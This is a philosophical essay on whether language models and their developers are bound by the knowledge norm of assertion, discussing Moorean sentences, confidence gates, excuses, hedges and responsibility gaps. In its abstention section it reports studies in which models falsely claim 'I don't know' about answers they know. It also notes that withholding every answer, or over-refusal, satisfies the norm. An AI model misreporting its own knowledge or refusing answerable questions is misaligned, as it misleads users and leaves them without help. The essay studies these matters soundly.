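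Philosophers disagree about whether language models respond to norms. The *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that models only conform to regularities that resemble rules. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that models do respond to norms, because they adjust their replies when users correct them, but that they don't own those norms. Owning them would require models to treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to.

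Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how 12 models handle one such rule. They used sentences like Moore's, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models usually recognised that it was odd for a speaker called Robin to assert this. When Robin instead read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as a comment, the models with reasoning switched on accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often on average, so they distinguished asserting a sentence from reciting it.

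The researchers also asked what a speaker could say who disbelieves something that the evidence shows to be true. The models answered that the speaker could only deny it, which follows a norm of saying what one believes, even against the evidence. But when asked who might say the Moorean sentence, they included this speaker. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Their experiment concerned imagined speakers, so it doesn't show what guides the models' own answers.

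TruthRL shapes a model's behaviour by a standard of truth rather than knowledge, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knows. The training might produce answers that satisfy the knowledge norm, but only because known answers are true more often than guesses.

It may not matter that the corrections came earlier, since people also form habits through past correction. A better test of guidance is whether the model changes its behaviour when the standard changes. Kalai and colleagues' test of behavioural calibration would check this by varying the stated confidence threshold. But the standard would still be a probability of being right, and the lottery cases suggest that this may not be enough for knowledge.

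With a confidence gate, the model answers every question as it would without one, and the gate then filters the answers. If the model alone is the speaker, the norm doesn't guide it. The whole system does hold back doubtful answers, if we count that as the speaker, but the gate only compares a score with a threshold that a person chose.

The developer can understand the norm and choose the threshold because of it. But the developer makes this choice before users ask their questions, and accepts that some released answers will break the norm, because the only way to guarantee that none do is to release no answers.

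### Breaking the norm with an excuse

Defenders of the knowledge norm often say that a speaker can break it blamelessly. *No Need for Excuses* (Schechter, 2017) discusses Jones, who glances at a usually reliable clock and says that it is 2:05. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier, so he doesn't know the time. On the standard defence, Jones has broken the norm but has an excuse, like someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport but whose car breaks down on the way.

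Williamson explains the excuse with two further norms. The first is to be the sort of person who follows the original norm, and the second is to do what such a person would do in any given situation. After looking at that clock, Jones does what a speaker who generally asserts only what they know would do. A system that copies a misprint from an excellent reference work might have a similar excuse, but DeepSeek-V3 would not have one for giving three different dates for one birthday.

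Cohen and Comesaña (2013) argue in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic* that mistakenly believing one is complying with a norm is not enough to excuse breaking it. The belief usually has to be rational as well. They compare two surgeons who give a patient a lethal drug, both believing that it is the right one. The first has an excuse because a lab technician switched the labels, but the second has none, having carelessly taken the nearest bottle. They allow exceptions, such as a surgeon who was careless because of a minor stroke.

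A developer whose reference answers contain hidden errors is like the first surgeon, and one who never audits the system is like the second. But even a careful developer expects some answers to be false, whereas the first surgeon had no reason to expect a death. The developer might have an excuse for each false answer, but can't claim that false answers were unexpected. To defend the policy as a whole, the developer needs a justification, such as evidence that the true answers help users more than the false ones harm them.

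The model is harder to excuse. Mikkel Gerken points out that believing "I know this" takes some sophistication, so some speakers might be unable to form the belief that is supposed to excuse them. Schechter thinks defenders of the norm can answer this by basing the excuse on the speaker's evidence or by exempting simple speakers, as young children are exempt from some rules. But if models are exempt, the norm gives no reason to criticise even DeepSeek's dates.

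Schechter's stronger objection to excuses is that Jones ought to tell the time when someone asks, and people could criticise him for keeping quiet. An excuse would explain only why he is blameless for answering. Politeness doesn't explain why he ought to answer either, because "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would be just as polite. Schechter concludes that there is probably no norm specific to assertion.

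The objection also shows why the knowledge norm can't be a developer's only standard. The norm never requires anyone to assert anything, so over-refusal doesn't violate it, and even a gate that withheld every answer would satisfy it.

### What a model claims when it abstains

An abstention can itself be an assertion. The table shows what the knowledge norm would require for several replies to a question about Kalai's birthday.

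| Reply | Claim | What the speaker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "3 July" | Kalai's birthday is 3 July | that it is |
| "I don't know" | the speaker doesn't know the date | that it doesn't know |
| "3 July. I am sure." | the date, and the speaker's confidence | both |
| "Probably in autumn" | autumn is likely | that autumn is likely |
| "No answer passed the check" | the gate withheld the answer | that it did |
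| no reply | none | nothing |

A model that says "I don't know" when it knows the answer is making a false claim, and this probably happens often. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and later made it guess. Their figures imply that it guessed right after about 36% of those replies. Some of these correct guesses may have been lucky, but in the other cases the model had denied knowledge that it had. A gate that silently withheld the same answers would have been equally unhelpful, but would not have made a false claim.

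A true "I don't know" can also break the norm. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give this reply to a random 30% of questions. At that stage of training, the reply was true of any particular question only by luck, so the model did not know that it lacked the answer. To follow the norm when saying "I don't know", a speaker needs a kind of self-knowledge that it doesn't need when answering "3 July".

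R-Tuning's "I am sure" and "I am unsure" are ambiguous, because they can describe the model's confidence or warn the user about the answer. If a model confidently repeats the same wrong date, R-Tuning trains it to add "I am unsure", which correctly warns the user but misdescribes the model's confidence. R-Tuning-U, which uses the consistency of the model's answers, trains it to add "I am sure", which is true of its confidence but misleads the user about the date.

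One could reply that a model trained to produce these phrases is only reciting them, as Robin recites a line from a worksheet, and so asserts nothing. If so, the model can't break the norm, but users also have no reason to treat the phrases as information about what the model knows.

A developer who uses a gate can avoid the problem by wording its message carefully. If the gate replaces an answer with "I don't know", the system may make the same false claim as a tuned model. The message "No answer passed the check" is true whenever the gate withholds an answer, and the system's own records show it. Silence does not break the knowledge norm, but it may break other norms. Maitra and Weatherson note that Raj would have done something seriously wrong by not replying to Nik at all.

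### Hedged assertions

Lauffer, in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, compares two replies to someone who asks what a talk was about: "The talk was about population ethics" and "I believe that the talk was about population ethics". Both answer the question, but the second is a hedge, so the speaker takes less responsibility if it turns out to be wrong. If someone instead asks "What do you believe the talk was about?", the second reply only reports the speaker's state of mind.

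"Probably 3 July" can be a weaker assertion of the date, a report of the speaker's confidence, or a flat assertion that 3 July is likely. On the last reading, the norm requires the speaker to know that 3 July is likely. DeepSeek-V3 would then have broken the norm, because its repeated attempts gave no sign that any one date was likely. If the answer is a weaker assertion of the date, the speaker can know less, but the knowledge norm doesn't specify how much less.

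Peter van Elswyk and Christopher Willard-Kyle argue, based on how speakers hedge, that people may believe things they don't know. When speakers add "I believe", they commit themselves to believing the claim but not to knowing it. If belief required knowledge, the hedge would not weaken their commitment.

Lauffer, who thinks that belief requires knowledge, replies that a flat assertion can require more than knowledge. A doctor who has only heard from an assistant that a patient has cancer may know it, but should not flatly tell the patient so without knowing it in a better way, for instance from the patient's charts. "I believe" can then signal that the speaker lacks the kind of knowledge the listener needs. On this account, a medical language model might know something from its training and still need to consult a document before asserting it without a hedge.

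Maitra and Weatherson doubt that such phrases weaken a claim much. They argue that someone who says "I think that it's 3 July" usually also asserts that it is 3 July, because listeners can object by giving evidence for another date. This argument is weaker for "probably". Evidence for another date also makes 3 July less likely, so it would be a fair objection even if the speaker had asserted only the probability.

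A developer with an audit can more safely say that about 70% of answers with a given score are right. The developer can know this without knowing anything about Kalai. Users must then decide how far it applies to the date they were given.

### Who the norm binds

This report has so far considered the model, the whole system and the developer as possible speakers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots themselves make assertions. Part of their function is to inform. They also seem to perform different kinds of speech acts, since people object to false statements in their factual answers but not in their stories. And they can explain, defend and retract their claims.

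Williams and Bayne call chatbots proto-asserters rather than full asserters, and compare them to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" Toddlers have only some of the understanding, intentions and awareness of other minds that adult speakers have, and the same may be true of chatbots, though in different proportions. Williams and Bayne quote an objection from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel that assertion doesn't come in degrees. Even if it does, it is unclear what a partial asserter owes its listeners, or whether a false answer from one fully or only partly breaks the norm.

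In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current chatbots can't assert anything, even though training for correctness may give their output the function of describing the world. They hold that assertion is a social practice with norms, and that only a speaker whom others can sanction can take part. As Williams and Bayne explain this requirement, listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker.

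Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. TruthRL's penalty may be similar. It changes the model's behaviour, but that is no reason to think losing a point is bad for the model.

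The weak part of this argument is the appeal to interests. Butlin and Viebahn do not fully explain what having interests requires, although they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. Williams and Bayne add that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense either, yet children seem to be at least on the way to making assertions. Williams and Bayne would also say that a chatbot differs from the thermometer because it can defend and explain its claims. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, however, a chatbot that invented every answer would break no norm of assertion, and any fault would lie with someone else.

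The developer is the obvious candidate. Philip Nickel compares speaking machines to a child whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Green and Michel apply a similar idea to a police department that issues fines through an AI system and endorses whatever it produces. A developer who endorsed all of a chatbot's answers in this way would be asserting the false ones too, despite expecting some answers to be false.

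Most developers give no such endorsement, and nobody at the company has seen the user's question or the answer. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that an assertion creates an obligation to a particular listener. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a film starts at 8 pm, the user complains to the chatbot and the chatbot apologises. Its owner never told the user anything about the film. Löhr calls this a responsibility gap. Either chatbots don't really speak, or people have to broaden their idea of responsibility to include them, which Löhr prefers.

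The developer can be responsible in other ways without having asserted each answer. Löhr discusses an older example of a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may not be responsible for that delay, but may be responsible for selling such lifts without a warning. Similarly, a developer who sets a careless threshold can be at fault for the errors that follow.

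Developers also make assertions of their own. If a company says that 95% of its system's answers are right, the knowledge norm applies to it as it would to anyone else. A company that hasn't done an audit breaks the norm even if the figure is correct. But a user who receives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday can't accuse a company with a sound audit of asserting that date, because the company asserted only the error rate.
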